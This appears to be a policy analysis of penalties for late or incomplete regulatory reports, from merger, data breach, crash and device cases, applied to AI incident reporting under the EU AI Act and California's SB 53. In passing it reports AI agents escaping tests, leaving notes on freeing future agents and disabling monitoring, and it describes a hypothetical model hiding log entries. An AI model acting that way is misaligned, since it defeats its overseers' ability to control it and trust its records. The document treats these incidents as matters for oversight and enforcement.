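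In early 2016 Toshiba needed cash before its financial year ended on 31 March, so it put its medical equipment business up for sale. Canon wanted to buy it but couldn't get merger approvals that quickly. The companies therefore split the sale into two steps. A new holding company bought the voting shares for about €800, while Canon paid the full price for a small stake and options on the rest, which it would exercise once it had the approvals.

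Canon signed the deal on 17 March and notified the European Commission on 12 August, 148 days later. In *Case M.8179* (2019), the Commission treated the deal's two steps as a single takeover that Canon had begun when it signed.

On 18 March, one day after Canon announced the deal, an anonymous complainant had contacted the Commission with information from public sources. The Commission already knew that Canon wanted to buy the business, because Canon had asked it a week earlier to assign staff to the case. The complainant drew the Commission's attention to the way the companies had structured the sale. Toshiba's internal documents later showed that the company had considered this structure risky under competition law.

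The Commission fined Canon €14 million for failing to notify in time and another €14 million for taking control early. Canon's deal raised no competition concerns, whereas Altice had to promise to sell two Portuguese subsidiaries to win approval. This probably explains much of the difference between the two companies' fines. Canon lost its court challenge on 18 May 2022 (Malay Mail, 2022), when the General Court dismissed it "in its entirety", according to a summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

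If the Commission applies the same reasoning to AI, a provider that notifies it five months late about a fairly harmless model could pay a smaller fine than one that notifies it two months late about a dangerous model.

### Larger fines and newer cases

The Commission has come much closer to the 10 percent cap when fining a company for closing a deal early. In July 2023 it fined the gene-sequencing company Illumina €432 million, almost 10 percent of its turnover, for taking over the cancer-test developer Grail during the Commission's review. The Commission said Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the cost of abandoning the deal.

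The Commission withdrew Illumina's fine after the Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that the Commission had no authority to review the deal. An AI provider facing a large fine would have the same incentive to argue that the duty to notify never applied to its model.

In October 2026 the Commission fined the building materials company Kingspan €40 million for giving incorrect or misleading information during a merger review in 2021. The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026) reports that the Commission found four infringements, committed at least negligently. Kingspan did notify the deal, so the fine was not for a late notice. It was a little under 0.5 percent of Kingspan's recent annual sales, a larger share than Altice paid for its missed notice.

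A case against the media company Vivendi shows how long an investigation can take. In July 2023 the Commission began investigating whether Vivendi had taken control of the publisher Lagardère before getting approval. Vivendi lost a related court case on 3 June 2026. Satellifacts' *Vivendi / Lagardère* (2026) reported that the case concerned the Commission's objections to the takeover, but Vivendi (2026) said it concerned a request for information and announced an appeal. Vivendi's account is more plausible, because companies normally can't challenge the Commission's preliminary objections in court. The two sides were therefore still disputing a request for information nearly three years into the investigation.

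### The 72-hour notice for data breaches

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, has a duty much closer to AI incident reporting. Article 33 requires an organisation to notify its national data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The organisation can send missing details later. It must also keep a record of every breach so that the authority can check whether it complied.

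A notice sent after 72 hours must give reasons for the delay. The three US states and the EU's Code of Practice have no such rule for the AI incident reports they require.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 33 of the GDPR is 2 percent of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the notification deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for breaches that pose a high risk.

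Twitter's Irish subsidiary was about two days late in notifying Ireland's Data Protection Commission of a data breach. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' private tweets public, affecting at least 88,726 people in Europe. An outside researcher reported the bug on 26 December 2018, and by 3 January Twitter's lawyers in the United States recognised that it might be a data breach. But staff skipped a step in the company's procedure, so the subsidiary's data protection officer heard about it only on 7 January. The subsidiary notified the regulator the next day.

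Twitter argued that the 72 hours began on 7 January. The Irish authority decided that Twitter's subsidiary should have known of the breach by 3 January, since it couldn't blame its parent company for the delay. In December 2020 the authority fined Twitter €450,000 for the late notice and for poor records of the breach.

Other European authorities thought the fine Ireland first proposed for Twitter, between €135,000 and €275,000, was too low. German authorities calculated that the fine should be between about €7 million and €22 million. The European Data Protection Board, which settles such disputes, told Ireland to increase the fine but didn't specify an amount.

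Booking.com notified the Dutch data protection authority of a data breach 22 days late. Criminals had tricked staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates into revealing their login details, which gave them access to the data of more than 4,000 customers. The company heard about the breach on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February. It argued that it became aware of the breach only in early February, after its security team had investigated.

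The Dutch authority rejected this and fined Booking.com €475,000 in a decision it announced in March 2021. The authority's policy at the time set a standard fine of €525,000 for this kind of infringement, regardless of the company's size. The authority reduced this by €50,000 because Booking.com had limited the damage.

Ireland fined Meta €251 million in December 2024 over a 2018 breach that affected about 29 million Facebook accounts, 3 million of them in Europe. Most of the fine was for poor data protection in the design of Facebook's systems. Only €11 million concerned notification, of which €8 million was for leaving required information out of the notice and €3 million for inadequate records.

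Three months earlier, the same authority had fined Meta €91 million for storing passwords in readable form and for failing to notify and document the breach properly. It announced only the total, so it is unclear how much of the fine was for the notification failure.

### How the fines compare with the caps

The table includes only fines for infringements of the notification rules. The Twitter and Meta fines also cover poor records of the breach.

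| Case | What went wrong | How the authority found out | Fine | Share of turnover | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altice, 2018 | Notified 78 days after starting to take control | Newspaper report | €52.9 million after appeals | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Canon, 2019 | Notified 148 days after starting to take control | Anonymous complaint | €14 million | 0.046% | 0.46% |
| Twitter, 2020 | Two days late | Twitter's own notice | €450,000 | 0.017% | 0.8% |
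| Booking.com, 2021 | 22 days late | Booking.com's own notice | €475,000 | 0.0035% | 0.18% |
| Meta, 2024 | Incomplete notice | Meta's own notice | €11 million | 0.009% | 0.4% |

The shares for Altice and Canon are based on the latest turnover figures in the Commission's decisions, which are for 2016 and 2018. Those for Twitter, Booking.com and Meta are based on group-wide revenue in 2018, 2019 and 2023.

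A longer delay did not mean a larger fine. Canon took almost twice as long as Altice to notify and paid about a quarter as much. Booking.com missed its deadline by 20 more days than Twitter, but its fine was only €25,000 higher.

If OpenAI's fine under Article 101 were the same percentage of the maximum as Booking.com's was, it would be about $700,000, based on OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue. That is less than California's $1 million cap for a single violation. At Altice's percentage, OpenAI's fine would be about $10 million. Alphabet's would be about $21 million at Booking.com's percentage and $310 million at Altice's.

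These are rough guides, since five well-known cases are a small sample. The Twitter and Booking.com fines predate the 2023 guidelines, under which data protection authorities should consider turnover from the start when calculating a fine. Meta's fine came after the guidelines and was still only 0.4 percent of the cap.

### What carries over to the AI Act

The merger cases are the closest legal guide to Article 101 of the AI Act, because the Commission imposes the fines in both areas under much the same criteria. The Altice case shows that the Commission can impose separate fines when the same conduct breaches two duties. A provider that hides a model from the Commission might breach both the duty to notify and the duty to assess the model's risks. It is unclear whether each fine could reach 3 percent of turnover.

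Merger law is less helpful to the Commission on how long an infringement lasts. A provider's failure to send the AI Act's threshold notice arguably continues until it sends one. But EU courts treat a missed merger notice as an infringement that happens once, when the buyer starts to take control, and the Commission then has three years to act. If the courts treated a missed AI notice the same way, the Commission's five years to impose a fine would start at the deadline, and a provider that stayed silent long enough could avoid a fine.

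The Commission could reply that merger law separately penalises the period after a missed notice, because the buyer must not take control before approval. The AI Act doesn't require approval before a company trains or releases a model. If a missed AI notice counted as a breach at a single moment, the Act would have no direct way to punish a longer delay.

The GDPR cases are more useful than the merger cases for deciding when a deadline starts. Twitter and Booking.com both wanted to count from the day the right department learned of the breach, but the authorities counted from an earlier date. If an engineer noticed an AI incident weeks before the company's compliance team did, the Commission could similarly argue that the deadline started when the engineer noticed it. Courts in California or New York wouldn't have to follow European decisions, but they might find the reasoning persuasive.

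The ways the authorities discovered these violations are much harder to reproduce for frontier AI. Large mergers are usually public, and a buyer has a strong reason to notify eventually because it needs the Commission's approval to complete one lawfully. Rivals and journalists can also see that a deal exists, although Collins warned that outsiders are unlikely to detect some forms of early takeover. A training run can be entirely private, so a newspaper or an anonymous complainant may have nothing to notice until the provider releases the model.

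In all three GDPR cases, the company reported the breach itself, so the cases show how authorities treat late or incomplete notifications, but not how often companies never notify. Data breaches also have victims outside the company, such as customers who receive fraudulent messages and may complain, whereas an AI incident inside a developer may have no outside victims.

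## Late crash and medical device reports to US regulators

Makers of automated vehicles and medical devices have to report their own products' failures to US regulators by a deadline, as AI developers now do. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its reports. Its fines came to about $2.1 million, and it lost its permit to run driverless cars in California. Medical device manufacturers sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about 600,000 late reports in 40 months.

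### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet.

A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required Cruise to report the crash within a day and send an update on the tenth day. Cruise filed reports on 3 and 11 October. On the form, NHTSA asks what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise did not mention in either report that the car had moved again. It first described the dragging in a report of 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement between the agency and the company.

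NHTSA knew about the dragging before Cruise filed the first report, because Cruise had given it a video of the whole crash on 3 October. The agency still treated both reports as violations. A company can therefore owe a penalty for leaving an incident out of a formal report even if it has told the regulator about it informally.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the video Cruise showed its staff at a meeting ended at the car's first stop, and that the agency learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video at the meeting.

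Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that Cruise had meant to rely on the video to show officials what had happened. Poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The firm also found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the DMV meeting. Cruise therefore couldn't use the usual defence to a charge of late reporting, that the company hadn't yet understood what had happened.

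### Three fines and a suspended permit

| Date | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

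The commission that regulates passenger services in California imposed the smallest fine, $112,500, on Cruise (SFist, 2024). That is $7,500 a day for the 15 days that the commission said Cruise had withheld the full story. Cruise had offered $75,000.

NHTSA can also count each day as a separate violation. Cruise's first report stayed incomplete for 31 days and its second for 23, which makes 54 daily violations if each report counts separately. At the current maximum of $27,874 a day, the total would be about $1.5 million, almost exactly what Cruise paid. The match may be a coincidence, because the daily maximum was slightly lower at the time and the consent order includes no explanation of the amount. But it suggests the penalty was close to the most NHTSA could have sought over those two reports. By comparison, the European fines for late notices were at most 2.5 percent of their caps.

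The $1.5 million also settled any civil penalties for Cruise's other crash reports up to that date. Cruise had reviewed its past reports and added details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The settlement gave NHTSA much more information about Cruise than the standing order alone would have, because it required the company to report every 90 days on its operations, software updates and traffic violations, and to meet agency staff every quarter.

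The Justice Department charged Cruise over its first written report, and Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. They entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge later if the company keeps to the terms. Cruise had to cooperate with the government and set up a compliance programme.

### The permit mattered more than the money

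Cruise's three fines came to $2,112,500. Its owner, General Motors (GM), reported that Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, which means it lost as much as it paid in fines about every seven hours. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million, several times the combined fines.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, without going to court first. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* correctly describes this as a suspension, though an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024) called it a revocation. A suspension meant Cruise could still hope to get the permits back. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. Its chief executive resigned that month, and in December it laid off about 900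 people, nearly a quarter of its staff.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion. NHTSA later closed its investigation into the cars' safety, partly because Cruise had stopped operating and none of its driving systems remained on public roads. Most of the extra reporting that Cruise had agreed to in September 2024 never came due.

GM blamed the end of its $10 billion robotaxi business on the cost of building up a fleet and growing competition. The DMV's main reasons for suspending Cruise's permits were that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had fully described the dragging on the first day, so the evidence doesn't show that the incomplete report destroyed the business.

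There is some evidence that the omission affected the DMV's response. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department asked the company to halve its fleet but left its permits in place. The October crash was worse, so the comparison is rough, but the department chose suspension over this milder measure once it believed that Cruise had misled it.

Even if the omission caused only a small part of Cruise's losses, that part could easily exceed $2.1 million. A suspension immediately stops a company's revenue and worries its investors, and the authority doesn't have to put a dollar value on a late or incomplete report. But it is a blunt punishment for a late report about a minor crash. None of the three state AI acts requires a permit that an authority could suspend.

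### Tesla's late crash reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after noticing that the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. The cars were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need a human to supervise. Tesla had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It sent many of the late reports in a single batch and the others one by one, according to the opening notice (NHTSA, 2025).

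Tesla said that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed it. Whether this is a defence depends on when Tesla received "notice". NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines notice as information from any source and in any form, whether or not the company has verified it. If a faulty part in the car stopped the crash data from reaching Tesla, the reporting period may not have started until someone complained or a newspaper covered the crash. If the data reached Tesla's computers but its software failed to flag it, NHTSA could argue that Tesla had received the information, even if nobody had looked at it. An AI developer would face the same argument if its logs recorded an incident but nobody read them.

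NHTSA is investigating Tesla's crash reporting. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated 25 September, the agency lists 123 potentially late reports and asks when Tesla first received notice of each crash. It also asks about faulty communication parts in the cars and failures in the company's own systems. For reports that Tesla attributed to an "Internal Data Process Review", it asks when the first employee heard about the crash.

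NHTSA replaced this letter on 10 October with a partly narrower one. In the first letter, it had told Tesla to list every reportable crash that the company knew of from customers' claims but had not reported. In the second, it instead asked how Tesla handles complaints that the company's own data doesn't support and, citing a newspaper article, asked why Tesla hadn't reported a crash that killed four people. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching its "older data" for crashes that its systems had missed.

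That search may help explain why so many late reports arrived together. NHTSA has good reason to investigate the delays, but punishing Tesla for reports the search turned up may make other companies less keen to search their own data.

The potential penalty is far larger than under the state AI acts. A single report filed 180 days late could cost about $5 million at the current daily maximum, while California caps the penalty for a late incident report at $1 million, however long the delay. NHTSA's cap for a related series of violations is $139,356,994. If the agency counted all 123 reports as one series, Tesla would reach that cap once each report was 41 days late. The capped penalty would be only about 0.14 percent of Tesla's 2024 revenue.

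Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a penalty or said that it had closed the inquiry. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency kept the reporting order in its current form and planned to turn it into a permanent rule. It also pointed out that companies can have notice of a crash from sources other than the data that cars transmit.

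### What a late crash report can delay

One of the 123 reports covers a crash that helped prompt a separate NHTSA investigation into whether FSD can handle glare, fog and dust. The agency opened that investigation in October 2024 after finding four crashes in these conditions in companies' reports. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) put the number of Teslas covered at about 2.4 million. A late crash report can therefore delay evidence of a defect that affects many more cars.

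Another of the four crashes killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024, 212 days later, and the next day began developing an update to the system that detects poor visibility. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified. Tesla may have met the reporting deadline if it learned of the fatal crash only in June, but if it had known months earlier, it could have started on the update sooner.

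NHTSA's list of 123 doesn't include this report, whose number appears in *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) Crashes Investigated After Fatality*. The agency may have accepted Tesla's explanation for it, or the list may be incomplete.

NHTSA may never receive reports of some crashes. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal warned in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that a crash can destroy the equipment that transmits data to Tesla. The company's automated system then receives no data, so some of the worst crashes may be among the easiest to miss.

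Crashes on public roads at least leave other evidence. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, used the city, time and type of car to match Tesla's reports to fatal crashes in the local news, even though Tesla had redacted nearly all of its descriptions of what happened. The same method can reveal a missing report if a journalist finds that a crash in which the system was on matches none of the reports.

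### 600,000 late reports on medical devices

Medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., BMJ, 2025) measured how often manufacturers met this deadline.

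The study covered 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, the study compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

| Time from the manufacturer's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
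| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. These delays look more like the result of backlogs, or of manufacturers later deciding that they should have reported old complaints, than of companies narrowly missing the deadline while finishing an investigation. Near misses would have put most late reports soon after day 30.

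Late reports were less common for the most serious events. About 7 percent of death reports (1,004) were late, compared with 13 percent of injury reports and 14 percent of malfunction reports. Manufacturers may have given deaths priority or found it easier to recognise that a death was reportable.

Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports, so a regulator with few inspectors could prevent most late reports by correcting the practices of those three companies. But a manufacturer of a widely used device files many reports, so a large number of late ones doesn't necessarily mean that it files a larger share of its reports late than its competitors do.

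The study's 30-day test could misclassify reports in both directions. Some events require a report within five working days, so the test would count some late reports as on time. The FDA can also give manufacturers different schedules, so some reports that appeared late may have been lawful. The study also relied on dates that manufacturers supplied, and it couldn't count events that nobody reported.

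### Event dates, notice dates and filing dates

If every report includes the event date and the filing date, a regulator can measure every company's delays with little effort. It can see which companies take longest, whether delays are growing, and whether companies report old incidents in batches. NHTSA found Tesla's delays from the reports themselves, without an informant or an inspection.

But the gap alone doesn't prove that a report was late, so NHTSA had to ask Tesla 123 times when Tesla first received notice. The BMJ study could measure lateness directly because manufacturers state on the FDA's form when they received the information. The state AI acts don't require that date in incident reports.

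Companies supply the date of notice themselves, so one that missed the deadline could hide it by giving a later date or leaving the field blank. In the BMJ study, blank and invalid dates outnumbered late reports, and nobody can tell how many of them concealed a missed deadline. A regulator could reduce this problem by rejecting reports without a date and checking a sample of dates against companies' complaint files.

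### Penalties for late device reports

It is unclear whether any of the late reports in the BMJ study led to a penalty. The FDA often responds to poor reporting with a warning letter, in which it tells the manufacturer to correct the problem but doesn't impose a fine.

Federal law also makes it unusually hard to impose civil fines for late device reports. The FDA can seek them only if the breach was significant or knowing, or created a risk to public health. The statute caps them at $15,000 per violation and $1 million in a single proceeding, before adjustments for inflation. Under these caps, a manufacturer fined in one proceeding for 100,000 late reports would pay at most $10 per report.

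Criminal cases have produced much larger sums. In 2003 EndoVascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $92.4 million over a device for treating weakened arteries. The company had reported 172 malfunctions to the FDA but knew of more than 2,600 others, including some in which patients died. The FDA learned of this through an anonymous letter from seven employees. In 2018 the Japanese company Olympus paid $85 million after admitting that it had failed to file required reports about infections linked to one of its endoscopes.

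These cases depended on a rule that the state AI acts lack. If a manufacturer fails to file a required report, federal law treats the device as "misbranded", and shipping a misbranded device between states is a crime. Each further sale can therefore add to the manufacturer's liability. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer that fails to file a required incident report can keep selling access to its model without increasing the penalty.

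## How a regulator could learn that a deadline was missed

To penalise a missed deadline, an authority has to learn that something reportable happened and then prove when the company knew about it. Outsiders can sometimes discover the event, but usually only the company's files show when it knew. A company that missed the deadline has little reason to volunteer that information.

### The company's own late report

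In the European data breach cases and the Tesla inquiry, the authorities learned of the delays from the companies' own reports. A company decides when to send a late report, and may do so because new lawyers have reviewed old incidents or because it expects an employee to disclose them.

Under the state acts, such a report reveals the event and its date, but not when the company discovered it. An authority that looks only at late reports would also miss companies that never file, and could wrongly conclude that the least honest developers meet their deadlines.

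### Employees

Employees may know what happened and when their colleagues first discussed it. They could contact the authority the day after a missed deadline, but some will wait until they have changed jobs. That could be too late in California, where the state probably has only a year to sue.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency, and that failing to report an incident on time violates SB 53. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company broke the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who qualifies for protection, but the general law makes that narrowing less important for missed deadlines.

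When a company has broken no law, SB 53 protects only whistleblowers who are "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who saw agents escape from a test without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's agents did, might have no missed deadline to report and would have to meet this much harder standard.

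LawAI also points out that California's protections leave out contractors and outside evaluators, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. New York's general whistleblower law is broader because it covers contractors and protects warnings about serious danger to even one person.

An employee may also not know whether the company filed a report. Tarn's engineer saw the model hide log entries, but the legal department would have filed the report, which is confidential. Companies have some reason to tell staff that they have filed, since this avoids unnecessary complaints to the Attorney General. But if Tarn announces only that it has reported the incident, the engineer still can't tell that the report was two months late.

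The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53 for a missed report. The employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat than the retaliation fine. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), if a covered employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can also order the developer to pay the employee's legal fees.

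Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If Tarn's engineer uses it in March, the company will find it hard to argue that nobody senior knew before the summer. But LawAI warns that a company could probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if few employees have access to the channel.

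The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Follow-up questions are useful when a deadline has been missed, because AI Office staff can ask who knew what in which week.

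The AI Office has committed to acknowledging each report within seven days and giving the results of its investigation within three months, or six at most, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers and advised on the tool, notes that protection against retaliation for reporting AI Act violations began only in August 2026. This protection applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law. Since California's general whistleblower law covers violations of American rules, an engineer in San Francisco who reveals a missing EU notice may have no protection under either law. AIWI suggests that some could qualify for whistleblower protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission if the company also misled its shareholders.

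### Victims, customers and journalists

Victims such as Hugging Face know when they were attacked, but not when the developer learned of the attack. At first, they may not know whose model was responsible. An incident that stays inside the developer has no outside victim to report it.

Journalists can sometimes get closer to the date of knowledge because employees talk to them. In their August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues quoted press reports that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how future agents could free themselves, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. If those reports are accurate, they identify documents that could show what OpenAI knew before July. An anonymous source in a newspaper is only a lead, so the state would still need the documents or a witness.

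Members of the public can report incidents through Cal OES's portal. The EU's system is more restrictive. Its general form, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, including the duty to report serious incidents in Article 55. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file those complaints through a separate channel, described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. Neither channel lists the threshold notice in Article 52.

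### Published documents and the Midas Project's complaint

Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with most major releases. SB 53 requires a similar report before or at release. An authority can compare the dates in these documents with its own files. If Tarn's system card says the model hid log entries "in early March", Tarn can't credibly claim it discovered this on 10 May. But a system card may appear months after an incident, the developer decides which incidents to describe, and a model that Tarn uses only internally doesn't need one.

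Outsiders can find possible violations by reading a developer's published documents. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over the newly released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Under OpenAI's safety framework, that rating called for safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project compared the framework with the model's safety report and concluded that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

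OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had found no such autonomy. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, rejected OpenAI's defence that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

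By early December 2026, the Attorney General had announced no action over the complaint. Still, the Midas Project took only about a week after the release to make a specific allegation that a court could test.

The Midas Project could do this because both documents were public. Outsiders can check some published documents for lateness in the same way. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and archived web pages can show when the text changed. To detect a missed incident report, the Midas Project would need to know what Cal OES had received, which is confidential.

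The EU's threshold notice is a partial exception, because Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If a large model is on sale but not on the list, anyone can ask why, although the Commission may not have updated the list.

### Estimating training compute from outside

Researchers can estimate a model's training compute without the developer's help. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes a method that multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of training and the share of peak speed achieved in practice, usually 30 to 50 percent. Suppose a journalist reports that Tarn trained a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of peak speed, the total is about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU threshold.

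Uncertainty about chip speed only moves this result between about 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^25. Whether all 10,000 chips were used for one model for the whole 90 days matters much more. When a developer publishes too little for this calculation, researchers can make a less precise estimate by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, sorts its estimates into three grades and gives each grade a margin of error that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The last column follows from those margins.

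| Grade | True value lies within | Smallest estimate that puts the whole range above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times the estimate, either way | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times | 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.1 × 10^26 |

Tarn's model would only just clear the threshold even if Epoch AI gave its estimate the top grade, which it reserves for cases where the developer has published most of the details. An estimate is even weaker evidence of when the notice was due. With a threefold error either way, a steady 90-day run could have passed 10^25 operations between day 10 and day 90.

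The Commission can ask Tarn for the actual compute figure without having a precise one itself, so an estimate is useful mainly as a reason to ask. Estimates are usually possible only after a model's release, and less prominent models may never be estimated at all. Epoch AI warns that models with less compute are less likely to be publicly documented, so more will go unnoticed as the leading models move further above the 10^25 threshold.

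Outsiders also struggle to tell which developers meet the state threshold of 10^26. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers under SB 53, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. The legislature seems to have anticipated this difficulty, because it told California's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

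### Comparing reports to different authorities

The Commission could use New York's public list of registered large developers to look for missing notifications. Every company on the list has trained, or begun to train, a model far above the EU's compute threshold. Staff could quickly identify any that sell models in Europe but have never notified the Commission. They would still have to find out which model exceeded the threshold and whether the company had placed it on the EU market.

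To compare incident reports, the authorities would have to share confidential reports with each other. If a company reported an incident to New York in March and to California in June, that would strongly suggest it knew about the incident by March. The comparison fails if the company told nobody, or if the two laws didn't both require a report.

Cal OES can also compare a developer's documents with each other. Its incident form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use, which the regular risk summaries also cover. Suppose Tarn's first-quarter summary, sent in April, mentions a model that hid log entries. If Cal OES has no incident report from Tarn, it has found a possible violation within weeks, and the summary proves that Tarn knew about the episode by April. But Tarn writes the summary and could leave the episode out, or choose to send summaries less often.

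Cal OES's first yearly report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Even if the report gives only an anonymous total, a total of zero for 2026 would show that Cal OES had reviewed no report about the OpenAI agents that disabled monitoring. Starting the same day, the Attorney General must publish similar totals for whistleblower reports.

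### Auditors and evaluators

Illinois's auditors might see when staff first logged an unreported incident, but their work doesn't begin until 2028, so an incident from early 2027 could remain hidden for more than a year.

Evaluators whom a developer hires to test its models may learn of an incident much sooner. They also keep records that the developer can't alter, such as the date they told it about a worrying result. SB 53 makes large developers disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and the Attorney General can use those disclosures to decide whom to subpoena. Without a subpoena, an evaluator has good reasons to stay silent, since its contract may require secrecy and the developer can stop hiring it.

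A developer can also keep the question of timing out of an outside review, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research.

### Proving when the company knew

A subpoena in California, or an information request from the Commission, is the most direct way to obtain the relevant date. An authority usually needs some suspicion before it uses either, so it mostly uses these powers to prove what another source has suggested.

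Investigations can take months. California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena 71 days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). When he sued 47 days after serving it, the state was still complaining about what it had received. But his inquiries revealed events that outsiders had missed, since OpenAI allegedly admitted to many more losses of control than it had disclosed publicly.

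These are the records most likely to prove when a company knew:

| Record | What it could prove | Duty to keep it under the AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Incident tickets, in which staff log problems | When someone first flagged the event and who read it | EU: providers must document serious incidents. California: no specific duty |
| Evaluation and monitoring logs | What the model did and when an alert went off | No clear duty to keep the raw logs |
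| Messages between employees | What staff thought had happened | None |
| Board papers | When senior managers knew | None, though California requires internal whistleblower reports to reach directors |
| Bookings and budgets for computing power | When a provider knew a run would pass the threshold | EU: the compute used must be in the technical documentation, but not the bookings |

The only retention period in SB 53 requires a developer to keep, for five years, any information it redacts from its published documents. That would help the Attorney General if Tarn had blacked out a date in its system card, but it doesn't cover a ticket or a message that Tarn never intended to publish.

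The EU is stricter about record-keeping. According to the European Commission, providers must keep their technical documentation up to date throughout a model's life. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. But a company that decides an event wasn't a serious incident might not apply that promise to its records of the event, which are the ones an authority would most want to see.

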